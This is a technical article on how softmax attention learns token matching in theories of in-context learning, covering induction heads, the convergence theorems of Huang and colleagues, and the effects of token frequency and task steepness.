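# Softmax attention and token matching in theories of in-context learning

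## Softmax attention, in-context learning and what counts as a match

Transformers, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, use softmax attention to move information from one place in a text to another. A model can use this operation for token matching, which means finding earlier occurrences of the current word and using the text there to predict what comes next. Since 2023, a series of mathematical papers has proved that gradient-based training leads to this behaviour in small transformers trained on artificial data.

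A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a list of numbers called its embedding. In theoretical papers, the tokens are often abstract symbols from a finite alphabet, and their embeddings are orthogonal vectors of length one. The dot product of two such embeddings is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, so the model needs little more than a dot product to test whether two tokens match. Real embeddings fit this pattern less neatly. The query token is the one for which the model must produce a prediction, usually the last in the prompt.

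In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny". A model that continues with "Susie" is learning in context if it finds the earlier "Granny" in the prompt and copies the next word, but not if it relies on an association stored in its weights.

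Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of the term "in-context learning" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Some researchers mean that a model can do a new task after seeing a few examples of it. Others mean that a model's predictions improve as the context gets longer. In many of the proofs, which follow the first use, the model receives a prompt of pairs, $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$, then a new $x$, and must predict $f(x)$. Each prompt has its own function $f$, so memorising one function doesn't help.

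### One attention head

An attention head multiplies each token's embedding by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, the key for what a position offers to such a search, and the value for what it hands over if the search selects it. Write $q$ for the query vector at the query token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value at position $j$, and $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors. The head computes

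$$s_j = \frac{k_j^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under these weights. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the weights, so only differences between scores matter. This is the standard form of attention, as in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Theoretical papers usually drop the square root and merge the query and key matrices into one matrix $Q$, so that the score of position $j$ is $x_j^\top Q\,x_{\text{query}}$. A full transformer has many layers, each with several heads running in parallel. In a language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

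The match score is the attention score, before the softmax, of a context token that matches the query. The attention share is the fraction of attention on a token or group of tokens after the softmax. Concentration means that the matching tokens' share approaches one during training.

Researchers use conflicting names for the numbers that go into the softmax and the shares that come out. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, use "attention score" for the share and "bilinear attention weights" for the numbers before the softmax. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use "attention scores" for the numbers before the softmax. Barez and colleagues call the share an "attention weight". Readers have to check which quantity a paper means by "score", because the numbers before the softmax have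 no upper limit, while a share cannot exceed one.

A token-match feature is a learned quantity that is large when two tokens or two short histories are the same and small otherwise. For example, training can make the merged matrix $Q$ produce a large value for a token paired with itself and a small value for a token paired with any other. "Token-match feature" is a description, not a standard term. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single head in the language model GPT-2 Small, uses "'same matching' QK matrix" for much the same thing. Interpretability researchers also use "feature" more narrowly. Barez and colleagues, for example, use it to mean a structure in a model's activations that corresponds to some concept.

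### How large the match score has to be

Suppose a prompt contains $K$ types of token, each equally often. The matching type has score $A$ and every other type has score zero. Each matching token then contributes $e^A$ to the sum in the softmax and every other token contributes $e^0 = 1$. The number of copies per type cancels, and the attention share of the matching type is

$$p = \frac{e^A}{e^A + K - 1}.$$

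The share matters because it fixes the error of the prediction. Let each type carry one label, and let the labels be uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, as they are in the linear task of Huang and colleagues. The head returns the average of the labels weighted by attention share, and its mean squared error comes to $(1-p)^2 K/(K-1)$. For ten types:

| Match score $A$ | Attention share of the matching type | Mean squared error |
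|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4.39 | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| 6.79 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

At $A=0$ the head spreads its attention evenly and returns the average of all ten labels, which is nearly useless. An attention share of one half requires a score of $\ln(K-1)$, which grows slowly with the number of types: 2.20 for ten types and 6.91 for a thousand. Raising the share from one half to 0.99 requires another 4.6, whatever $K$ is. No finite score gives a share of exactly one, so attention only approaches one in the theorems, and the weights in these models often keep growing for as long as training lasts.

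The same expression appears in *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025), where the model must recall the word that came after a trigger word. The score is zero except at positions whose preceding token is the trigger, where in the simplest case it equals the learning rate times the number of training steps.

### Two kinds of match

In the pair task, the obvious strategy is a same-token match, which means finding the context $x$ that equals the query and reading its label. A single attention layer can do this if the prompt has the right layout. Huang and colleagues stack each $x_i$ on top of its label $y_i$ in one column, so that both sit at the same position; the head computes its scores from the upper part and averages the lower part. They also stop the query from attending to itself, because it would match its own column perfectly and the label there is a placeholder zero.

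Given a prompt of the form "A B … A", the model should predict B, so it must attend to the token *after* the earlier A. This is a successor match. Attending to the earlier A itself would be easy, but it would only copy A.

Muşat and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, ask for the label of a queried item, but their setup differs mainly in layout. Huang and colleagues stack each item and its label at one position, while Muşat and colleagues put them at alternating positions, so the label comes right after its item and the model needs two layers instead of one. A result about the stacked layout therefore has little bearing on ordinary text, where a word and its continuation are at separate positions.

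A match need not be exact. In the benchmark of Gonon and colleagues, the query is a transformed and noisy version of one context vector, and no two vectors in the prompt are equal, so the model must use correlation to find the match and copy its successor. Attention is harder to concentrate on the right token when other tokens also resemble the query. If the right token has similarity 1 to the query and a single rival has 0.9, a head that multiplies similarities by a scale factor needs a factor of about 46 to give the right token 99% of the attention the two share. With exact matching, where the rival's similarity is 0, a factor of about 4.6 is enough. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (2026) shows the same dependence by proving that the selected neighbour's share of attention tends to one at a speed governed by its margin over its rivals.

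### A successor match step by step

In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the example "Anna Oslo", followed later by "Anna", which the model should complete with "Oslo". The vector at "Oslo" initially contains no information about Anna, so a query for "Anna" doesn't match it. Two heads in successive layers solve this problem. The first, a previous-token head, copies the identity of each token into the next position. The second, an induction head, compares the query token with these copies and retrieves the token at the position where they match.

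Take the five-token prompt "Ben Rome Anna Oslo Anna", with the last "Anna" as the query token.

| Position | Token | Copy made by the first head | Score in the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | no earlier token | 0 |
| 2 | Rome | Ben | 0 |
| 3 | Anna | Rome | 0 |
| 4 | Oslo | Anna | $A$ |
| 5 | Anna | Oslo | 0 |

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) gives explicit weights for this circuit. In the first layer, the score depends only on position. It is large for the position just before and zero for all others. The softmax therefore gives the preceding position a share close to one, and the layer appends the preceding token to what each position already holds. In the second layer, the score is large where the appended token equals the query token, which here happens only at position 4. With $A = 6.79$, the share of "Oslo"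 is $891/(891+4)$, or about 0.996. The output layer then reads the original token at that position, not the appended one, and the model predicts "Oslo".

If the prompt is "A B … A C … A", the positions of B and C each have an A appended, and the head divides its attention equally between them. Its output gives the fraction of earlier occurrences of A that were followed by each token. In an in-context Markov chain task, each sequence has its own random probabilities for which token follows which. These fractions are the natural estimate of those probabilities and converge to them as the sequence grows.

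Cheng and colleagues call the three operations Carrying, Matching and Copying, and they tested where Carrying delivers its result. In Qwen3.5-4B, a released language model that mixes attention with other kinds of layer, they disrupted the path that brings the preceding token to the position of the answer. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a distractor. Restoring only the key vector at that position recovered 98% of the lost preference. This is good evidence that the copied token acts as part of the key, which the later query uses to find the answer, as listed in the second column from the right in the table. Olsson and colleagues, who found such heads in trained language models of many sizes, instead define an induction head by its behaviour, as a head that continues repeated sequences of random tokens, so a head can qualify even if no one has traced how it works.

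### What a convergence theorem asserts

Even if some setting of the weights performs a match, it takes a separate proof to show that training finds it. Training here means gradient descent. The loss $L$ measures how bad the predictions are, and its gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Proofs simplify this process in several ways.

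- Gradient flow lets the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights follow a differential equation, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$.
- The population loss averages over every prompt the data distribution can produce, as if the training data were infinite.
- A reduced model fixes or ties most of the weights and leaves a few to analyse.
- Stage-wise training updates one group of weights at a time and holds the others fixed.

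Some reductions to a simpler model are proved, while others rest on experiments. The two-layer model of Muşat and colleagues has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the embedding dimension. They prove that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training on the population loss keeps the weights in a 19-dimensional subspace. They then keep only three of the 19 coordinates, because in their experiments only those three grew large, and the circuit formed just as well and slightly faster without the other 16. Nichani and colleagues also relied on experiments, taking the form of their reduced model from the weights of transformers they had trained.

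In *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, Le, Lok and colleagues (2026) examine what changes when training data is finite. Their softmax head has two trainable numbers and estimates a cut-off from labelled points by attending to the largest point on the positive side. Under gradient flow on the population loss, the scale of the attention scores grows without bound, but only as the fourth root of training time, because the gradient shrinks with the inverse cube of the scale. Gradient descent with small steps behaves the same way. A finite training set adds errors to this shrinking gradient, so for $m$ training tasks of $n$ examples each, Le and colleagues can guarantee further sharpening only up to a scale of roughly the smaller of $m$ and $n$. The estimation error on a new context of $N$ points is then about $1/\min(m,n) + 1/N$, up to logarithmic factors. They do not claim that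 accuracy gets worse beyond that scale.

Huang and colleagues' theorem for balanced data is typical of its class. It assumes $K$ token types with orthonormal embeddings and roughly equal frequencies, a prompt length at least polynomial in $K$, a merged query-key matrix that starts at zero, and gradient descent on the population loss. Under these assumptions, the loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum within a stated number of steps. By then, the matching tokens' share of attention is at least one minus a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for all but a vanishing fraction of prompts. The value weight is fixed at 1, so the theorem covers how the model learns to attend to matching tokens but assumes how it uses their labels.

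Conditions like these are sufficient, so the theorems don't cover models that violate them. The conclusions can also be narrow. Nichani and colleagues prove that there exist learning rates and stopping times for which their two-stage procedure succeeds, which is weaker than proving that it succeeds with the usual settings. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) proves that one gradient step can put 99% of the attention on the last of the intermediate tokens a model writes before its answer. This guarantee holds with probability at least one quarter when only the key vectors are trained; for training all the weights, the paper offers a conjecture. Gonon and colleagues assume that a training run drives the loss to zero and satisfies some further technical conditions, and prove that the weights must then grow in a direction that makes the match ever sharper. Their theorem doesn't establish whether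 a given run will drive the loss to zero.

Depth is the feature that theoretical analyses most often leave out. In its review of earlier work, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two analyses of softmax training in models with more than one layer, including one by Nichani and colleagues. Muşat and colleagues provide another. Most of the theory therefore concerns the same-token match, while the circuit that people find in language models performs the successor match.

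## How one attention layer learns to attend to tokens equal to the query

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can learn to attend to tokens equal to the query. They describe their work as the first rigorous analysis of how softmax attention learns in context.

Two analyses from earlier that year each dealt with part of the problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training succeeds on an in-context regression task, but they removed the softmax. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, kept the softmax and trained a one-layer model to predict the next token. Attention in their model starts even, then shifts towards tokens that indicate one particular next token and often occurred with the query during training. This shift nearly stops before any single token receives all the attention.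 The model learns which tokens occur together across the training data, which is different from finding an earlier copy of the query.

### The task and the model

The $K$ token types are orthogonal unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which Huang and colleagues call features. A prompt contains $N$ inputs drawn at random from them, and in the balanced version of the task each type has probability roughly $1/K$. Each prompt also has its own random vector $w$, whose entries are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. The label of type $k$ in that prompt is the dot product $\langle w, v_k\rangle$. The query is another random draw from the same types.

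As described earlier, each input shares a column with its label, the query can't attend to itself and the value weight is fixed at 1. If $p_m$ is the attention share of all tokens of type $m$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_{m=1}^{K} p_m \langle w, v_m\rangle .$$

Gradient descent trains only the merged query-key matrix $Q$, which starts at zero, so at first every position gets the same attention. For a query of type $k$, two kinds of score matter:

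$$A_k = v_k^\top Q\, v_k, \qquad B_{k,n} = v_n^\top Q\, v_k \quad (n \neq k).$$

$A_k$ is the match score, and $B_{k,n}$ is the score of a wrong type $n$. The model has learned the match for type $k$ once $A_k$ is far enough above all the $B_{k,n}$.

### Why the match score can only rise

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\alpha_k$ to $A_k$ and $\eta\beta_{k,n}$ to $B_{k,n}$. Huang and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 gives the two updates:

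$$\alpha_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\; p_k \Big(\sum_{m\neq k} p_m^2 + (1-p_k)^2\Big)\Big],$$

$$\beta_{k,n} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\; p_n \Big(\sum_{m\neq k} p_m^2 - p_n - p_k(1-p_k)\Big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over all prompts. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the query is of type $k$ and 0 otherwise, so only prompts with a type-$k$ query change the scores for that query. The model therefore learns $K$ separate matches, each from about one prompt in $K$.

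The other two factors of $\alpha_k$ come from how a small increase in the match score changes the prediction. Let $y$ be the correct label. If $A_k$ increases by a small amount $\delta$, the softmax shifts some attention from all other tokens to the matching ones, and the prediction moves by $\delta\, p_k (y - \hat y)$. This moves it towards the correct label for any function $w$. The loss is half the squared error, so it falls by $\delta\, p_k (y-\hat y)^2$. Averaged over the random functions, $(y-\hat y)^2$ becomes the expression in the large brackets. So the update to the match score is the attention share times the squared error, averaged over prompts. Neither factor can be negative, so the match score never falls.

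The growth also reinforces itself through the share $p_k$. When the matching tokens have little attention, they have little influence on the output, so a change in their score hardly affects the loss. As the score rises, so does their share, which makes the next update larger. This continues until the error, the other factor, is small enough to slow the growth.

Raising the score of a wrong type $n$ pulls the prediction towards that type's label, which can help or hurt. In $\beta_{k,n}$, the term $-p_n$ is negative because attention on a wrong type is itself an error, and $-p_k(1-p_k)$ is negative because type $n$ takes attention away from the match. The positive term $\sum_{m\neq k} p_m^2$ is large when a few wrong types have most of the attention. Spreading that attention over more types would then help, because uncorrelated labels partly cancel when averaged.

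For example, suppose there are three types, and the match has an attention share of 0.1, one wrong type has 0.8 and the other has 0.1. For prompts with this query, the update is $+0.146$ for the match, $-0.192$ for the wrong type with the large share and $+0.046$ for the other wrong type. The score of a wrong type can therefore rise for a while when one type is much more common than the rest. Huang and colleagues show that with balanced data, the scores of wrong types barely move in the early phase of training.

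### The first step with ten token types

Take $K=10$, and let every prompt contain exactly the same number of tokens of each type. Before training, every type has an attention share of 0.1, and one prompt in ten has a query of type $k$. The first updates, before multiplying by the learning rate, are

$$\alpha_k = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times (9 \times 0.01 + 0.81) = 0.009,$$

$$\beta_{k,n} = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times (0.09 - 0.1 - 0.09) = -0.001.$$

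The match score rises by 0.009 and each of the nine other scores falls by 0.001, so the changes sum to zero. The changes also sum to zero at every later step and for any token frequencies, because adding the same amount to every score for a query doesn't change the loss, and so gradient descent never produces such a shift. Since the scores start at zero, $A_k$ and the nine $B_{k,n}$ always sum to zero.

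For any $K$, the first step is $(K-1)/K^3$ for the match score and $-1/K^3$ for the score of each other type, so the match score moves $K-1$ times as fast as any other. The initial weights give the match no advantage. Its advantage comes entirely from the labels, because matching tokens carry the correct label in every prompt and other tokens carry it only by coincidence.

With exactly equal counts, all the wrong types stay level with one another, and the update to the match score simplifies to $p(1-p)^2/(K-1)$, where $p$ is the matching tokens' share. It's then possible to calculate the whole course of training for very small steps:

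| Attention share of the match | Match score $A$ | Each other score $B$ | Update to $A$ | Training time (steps × learning rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 1.35 | −0.15 | 0.0165 | 104 |
| 0.50 | 1.98 | −0.22 | 0.0139 | 144 |
| 0.90 | 3.96 | −0.44 | 0.0010 | 723 |
| 0.99 | 6.11 | −0.68 | 0.00001 | 42,300 |

The update nearly doubles, peaking when the share is one third, and then shrinks. Self-reinforcement is much stronger with more types, because the share starts lower. With a thousand types, the largest update is about 148 times the first. Going from a share of 0.90 to 0.99 takes more than 50 times as long as all the training before it, because the update depends on the square of the error, which is close to zero by then.

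### The convergence theorem

Real prompts don't contain exactly equal numbers of each type. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 allows for this randomness. Besides roughly equal frequencies and a prompt length $N$ at least polynomial in $K$, it requires $\log(1/\epsilon)$ to be much smaller than a polynomial in $\log K$, where $\epsilon$ is the target for the loss. This condition lets $\epsilon$ shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/K$, but not exponentially fast in $K$. The theorem then guarantees that the loss comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after at most

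$$T^* = O\!\left(\frac{K^2\log K}{\eta} + \frac{K\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})}{\epsilon\,\eta}\right)$$

steps. By that time, if the query is of type $k$,

$$(1-p_k)^2 \le O(\epsilon)$$

for all but an exponentially small fraction of prompts. The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constants that don't depend on $K$ or $\epsilon$. The theorem therefore describes how training time grows, but it doesn't provide a number of steps for a particular model.

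Each term of $T^*$ covers one phase of training. The first phase lasts until the match score reaches $\log K$, when the matching tokens have a substantial share of the attention, about one half if the counts are equal and $K$ is large. During this phase, the match score rises by at least a constant times $\eta/K^2$ per step, while the other scores change about $K$ times more slowly. Dividing $\log K$ by $\eta/K^2$ gives the first term. Multiplying the number of types by ten therefore makes the bound on this phase more than a hundred times larger.

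In the second phase, the match score keeps rising and the other scores slowly fall. The gap between them must reach about $\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})$. As long as the error is above the target, the gap widens by at least a constant times $\eta\epsilon/K$ per step, which gives the second term. Both terms are calculated as if each phase ran at its slowest speed throughout, so they overstate the time. With exactly equal counts and large $K$, the first phase takes about $K^2/\eta$ steps and the second about $K/(2\epsilon\eta)$, with no logarithmic factors.

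The condition on the prompt length ensures that each type appears about $N/K$ times in nearly every prompt. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues require $N$ to be much larger than $K^3$. If the types are equally likely, $N$ must exceed $20K^3$, or 20,000 tokens for ten types, for the inequality they use to control the counts to guarantee that every type appears. The proof seems to require such long prompts more than the mechanism does. In the published version of the paper, they trained a model with three types and prompts of 60 tokens, far fewer than the 540 the inequality would require, and the attention still concentrated on the matches.

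### Lookup and regression

Huang and colleagues describe their task as in-context learning of linear functions, but it amounts to looking up an entry in a table that changes with every prompt. Because the $K$ vectors are orthogonal, every possible list of $K$ labels corresponds to some linear function. The labels of types 1 and 2 therefore contain no information about the label of type 3, and the only way to get a type's label is to find it in the prompt. The model doesn't have to do regression, which would mean using known points to work out a relationship that also holds at new points.

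Lookup and linear regression give different answers for a query like $v_1 + v_2$. If the labels of $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 3 and 5, a linear function must give 8. The softmax head returns a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, so if the prompt contains only these two types, its answer can't exceed 5. Zhang and colleagues trained a head without the softmax, which can regress because its weights on the labels can be negative and needn't add up to one. Their inputs came from a continuous Gaussian distribution, so a query almost never equals a vector in the prompt and lookup is useless. After training on such prompts, their model had an error competitive with that of the best linear predictor. Softmax heads can also move towards regression if the inputs are continuous. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, a 2025 analysis, finds that trained multi-head softmax models approximately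 implement a predictor based on gradient descent.

Lookup doesn't always need an exact copy of the query. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that a single softmax layer can learn to return the label of the context vector closest to the query.

The lookup view also explains why Huang and colleagues' model can handle functions that never occurred in training. Its attention depends only on the inputs, so a new function changes the labels but not the attention weights. If the matching tokens receive 99% of the attention, the prediction is off by at most 1% of the largest difference between the correct label and any other label in the prompt. A lookup works for any labels, so the function doesn't have to be linear. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) studies nonlinear functions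 on the same kind of fixed set of equally likely vectors.

### New input vectors

The theorem doesn't cover input vectors that were absent from training, and for some of them the trained head certainly fails. Let $u$ be a new vector, orthogonal to all $K$ types. Each gradient step changes $Q$ by a combination of terms $(x_i - x_j)\,x_{\text{query}}^\top$, where all the vectors are training types. Multiplying any such term by $u$, from either side, gives zero. Since $Q$ starts at zero, $u^\top Q\,u$ stays zero however long training lasts.

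Suppose that a prompt of 100 tokens contains 50 copies of $u$, and that the query is also $u$. All 100 scores are zero, so the head attends equally to every position and returns the average of all the labels. It has learned to match $v_1$ with $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $v_2$, but not to match equal tokens in general. A large multiple of the identity matrix could test equality in general, and Huang and colleagues use it to prove that a very low loss is possible. On the training types, it does as well as the matrix that training finds, so the loss does not favour it.

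The model is better at matching new vectors that are mixtures of training types. In the ten-type model from the table, at the point where the match has a share of 0.99, the query $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ has a score of 5.43 with a copy of itself and 3.84 with $v_1$ or $v_2$. The copy therefore gets only about five times as much attention as a token of type $v_1$, while the corresponding ratio for a query from the training set is 891. *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (2024) proves that trained attention can also work for patterns outside the training domain if they satisfy a certain condition.

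Trained token embeddings add a different obstacle. *To See the Unseen* (2026), a study of symbolic reasoning, found that the embeddings of tokens absent from training collapse, which makes it hard for transformers to reason with them. Most of its experiments used small models and propositional logic problems, but it also reports some evidence of collapse in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. In Huang and colleagues' model, the embeddings are fixed and perfectly distinct, but the match still fails because training never updated the relevant part of $Q$, so better embeddings alone would not fix it.

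Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect a trained model to handle new tasks but to need further training if the distribution of inputs changes. They leave correlated features to future work.

### What the fixed weights contribute

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for fixing the value weight at 1. Theorists often hold the last layer fixed, and in the linear attention of Zhang and colleagues the best value weight mainly rescales the output, which the softmax already normalises. Huang and colleagues also show that their restrictions on the weights raise the lowest achievable loss by at most an exponentially small amount. This shows what the model can represent, but not how a model with fewer restrictions would train.

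The proof that the match score never falls depends on this fixed weight. With a negative value weight, the head would return the labels with the wrong sign, and the first update would lower the match score. A positive weight that is free to change could also change how training proceeds. Suppose there are ten types in equal numbers and the match has half of the attention. The error is then lowest with a value weight of 1.8, which, compared with a weight of 1, would cut the mean squared error from 0.28 to 0.10 and reduce the update to the match score by about a third. A model with a free value weight could thus compensate for spread-out attention by scaling up its output, which would leave less error to remove by attending more to the match.

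Merging the query and key matrices also lets training start from zero. If they were separate and both started at zero, neither would receive any gradient. Some theory covers models with fewer restrictions. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* reviews one analysis that trains the query, key and value weights together and proves fast convergence under conditions on their initial values and the model's size.

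The best evidence that the restrictions aren't essential to the same-token match comes from an experiment. Huang and colleagues trained a more complete model than the one in their proof on three types, with an attention head, a feedforward network with layer normalisation and a final linear layer. They trained it on 300 prompts for 400 passes through the data, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With balanced data, the error fell at a similar pace for all three types, and the matching tokens' share of attention rose close to one. This is a very small test, but it suggests that the match can form when the value weight isn't fixed by hand and the training data are finite.

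### When the prompt contains no match

With $N$ random inputs from $K$ equally likely types, the chance that the query's type is missing is $(1-1/K)^N$. For ten types, this is 35% in a prompt of 10 tokens and less than 0.003% in a prompt of 100. The theorem's prompts are long, so a missing match is rare and has almost no effect on the loss.

If no token in the prompt matches the query, the head still has to distribute all of its attention. It does best by averaging the labels of all the other types, which gives a mean squared error of 1.11 for ten types. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so the head would do better to ignore the prompt, but it has no way to do so. The theorem doesn't cover how a model might learn to detect whether a match exists.

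In training prompts without a match, $p_k$ is zero, so these prompts contribute nothing to $\alpha_k$. If many prompts lack a match, the match score rises more slowly, but it still can't fall.

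## How token frequency, embedding distance and task steepness change the speed

In ordinary text, a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Huang and colleagues prove a second theorem for a simple version of this imbalance. One type makes up a fixed fraction of all tokens, however many types there are, and each of the others has a frequency of order $1/K$. The model, the zero starting point and the update rules for $A_k$ and $B_{k,n}$ stay the same, but the common type has a large attention share from the start, even when the query is of another type.

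### A rare query among common tokens

Take ten types, one with frequency 0.55 and nine with frequency 0.05, and let every prompt contain them in exactly these proportions. For a rare query of type $k$, with the common type as type 1, the first updates before multiplying by the learning rate are

$$\alpha_k = 0.05 \times 0.05 \times (0.3225 + 0.9025) = 0.0031,$$

$$\beta_{k,1} = 0.05 \times 0.55 \times (0.3225 - 0.55 - 0.0475) = -0.0076,$$

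where 0.3225 is the sum of the squared shares of the wrong types. The common type's score falls more than twice as fast as the match score rises, so training starts mainly by suppressing the common token. The scores of the other eight rare types rise slightly, by 0.0006 each, because their uncorrelated labels partly cancel.

If the query is the common type, its match score rises by 0.068, 22 times as fast as a rare query's. A factor of 11 comes from how often each query occurs. The remaining factor of two is the net effect of a larger starting share, which speeds up learning, and a smaller starting error, which slows it down.

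For very small steps, training on the rare query continues roughly as follows:

| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Share of the common type | Share of the match | Update to the common type's score | Update to the match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.0076 | +0.0031 |
| 115 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.0050 | +0.0050 |
| 300 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.0028 | +0.0084 |
| 365 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.0020 | +0.0071 |

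With ten equally common types, the match reached half of the attention at time 144, but here it takes about two and a half times as long. When the common type is the query, its tokens already have 90% of the attention by time 103. At that time, the mean squared error is about 0.01 for common queries but still 0.99 for rare ones, which is hardly better than always predicting zero.

### The four phases for a rare query

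Huang and colleagues divide training on a rare query into four phases. Their bounds hold for large $K$ and, as in the balanced case, for long prompts.

In the first phase, the common type's score falls while the other scores stay close to zero. The common type's update starts at order $1/K$, while the match score's update is of order $1/K^2$. The common type's update shrinks with the square of its share of attention, so the two updates become comparable once that share falls to about $1/\sqrt K$, which requires a score of about $-\tfrac12\log K$. The phase lasts at most $O(K^{1.98}\log K/\eta)$ steps.

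Growth in the match score then becomes the main change. It reaches $\tfrac12\log K$ in the second phase, which takes at most $O(K^2\log K/\eta)$ steps. The common type's score stays between $-0.51\log K$ and $-0.49\log K$ because its updates shrink as it falls.

By the start of the third phase, the matching tokens' share of attention has grown from order $1/K$ to order $1/\sqrt K$, which has increased the update to the match score to order $K^{-1.5}$. The score then grows from $\tfrac12\log K$ to $\log K$ within $O(K^{1.5}\log K/\eta)$ steps, raising the share to constant order.

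The fourth phase is convergence, as in the balanced case. It takes at most $O\big(K\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\epsilon\eta)\big)$ steps to bring the error for this query within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. For a common query, training starts in this phase and needs only $O(\log(\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\epsilon\eta))$ steps. This bound lacks the factor of $K$ because common queries occur in a constant fraction of prompts rather than one in $K$.

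The four bounds sum to the same order as the bound for balanced data, so the guaranteed time grows no faster with $K$. Imbalance changes which scores move first, but rare tokens still reach the same final accuracy. The theorem omits constant factors, such as the factor of two and a half in the ten-type example. The exponents also make the boundary between the first two phases look sharper than it is. For a thousand types, $K^2$ is only 15% larger than $K^{1.98}$. With ten types the phases overlap, since the match score has already reached 0.46 when its growth overtakes the suppression of the common type.

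### Steeper tasks

Label size affects the speed of training, as token frequency does. Doubling every label multiplies the squared error, and hence the gradient, by four. Under gradient flow, the attention shares then go through the same sequence of values four times as fast.

*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* develops this idea for functions that need not be linear. It keeps the single trainable query-key matrix, the zero start and the fixed value weight, and assumes that the functions are $L$-Lipschitz:

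$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The constant $L$ limits how steep a function can be. The functions must also be non-degenerate, meaning that each token type has at least one other type whose label differs from its own by an amount of order $L$ times the distance between the two types. This excludes constant functions, for example, because any distribution of attention would give the right answer and training would not teach the head to match tokens.

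In place of orthonormal embeddings, the paper assumes that all pairs of types are about the same distance $\Delta$ apart, where $\Delta$ is a constant. Labels then differ by about $L\Delta$. If the matching share is $p_k$, the error is about $(1-p_k)L\Delta$, and the update to the match score is of order

$$\Pr(\text{query is } v_k)\; p_k(1-p_k)^2\,L^2\Delta^2 .$$

As in the linear task, this is the share times the squared error.

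The paper gives two time bounds for reaching a loss of order $\epsilon^2$. They use a tolerance $\delta$ for how far the fraction of each token type in a prompt may differ from its expected value. Below a threshold of order $1/(\Delta\delta)$ for $L$, called the flat regime, the bound is

$$T_{\text{flat}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{K\log(K/\epsilon)}{\eta\,\delta^2L^2\Delta^2}\right).$$

Above the threshold, in the sharp regime, it becomes

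$$T_{\text{sharp}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{K\log(KL\Delta/\epsilon)}{\eta\,\epsilon\,\delta^2L^2\Delta^2}\right).$$

Within either regime, a steeper task or a larger embedding distance lowers the bound. Crossing the threshold adds a factor of about $1/\epsilon$ to the bound, because the same fraction of misplaced attention causes a larger error when labels differ more. Large gradients also require a smaller learning rate $\eta$, which offsets some of the gain.

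By Proposition 1, the final matching share is within order $\epsilon$ of one once the loss is of order $\epsilon^2$. The squared error is then of order $\epsilon^2$ for any function in the class, including those absent from training. These estimates treat $L\Delta$ as a constant. If the labels were almost equal, the loss could be low even with widely spread attention.

These bounds are weaker evidence than the update formula. The proof for the first phase treats the matching share as constant, but the preceding lemma guarantees only a share of at least order $1/K$. The dependence on $K$ therefore can't be compared with that in Huang and colleagues' theorem. The logarithm in the flat bound also makes training look faster than it is, because with the prompt lengths the theorem requires, $\delta$ can be as small as order $\epsilon$, which makes $1/\delta^2$ as large as $1/\epsilon^2$. The case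 for faster learning on steep tasks is strongest early in training. Later, a fixed error target requires more concentrated attention when labels are larger, which offsets the larger gradient.

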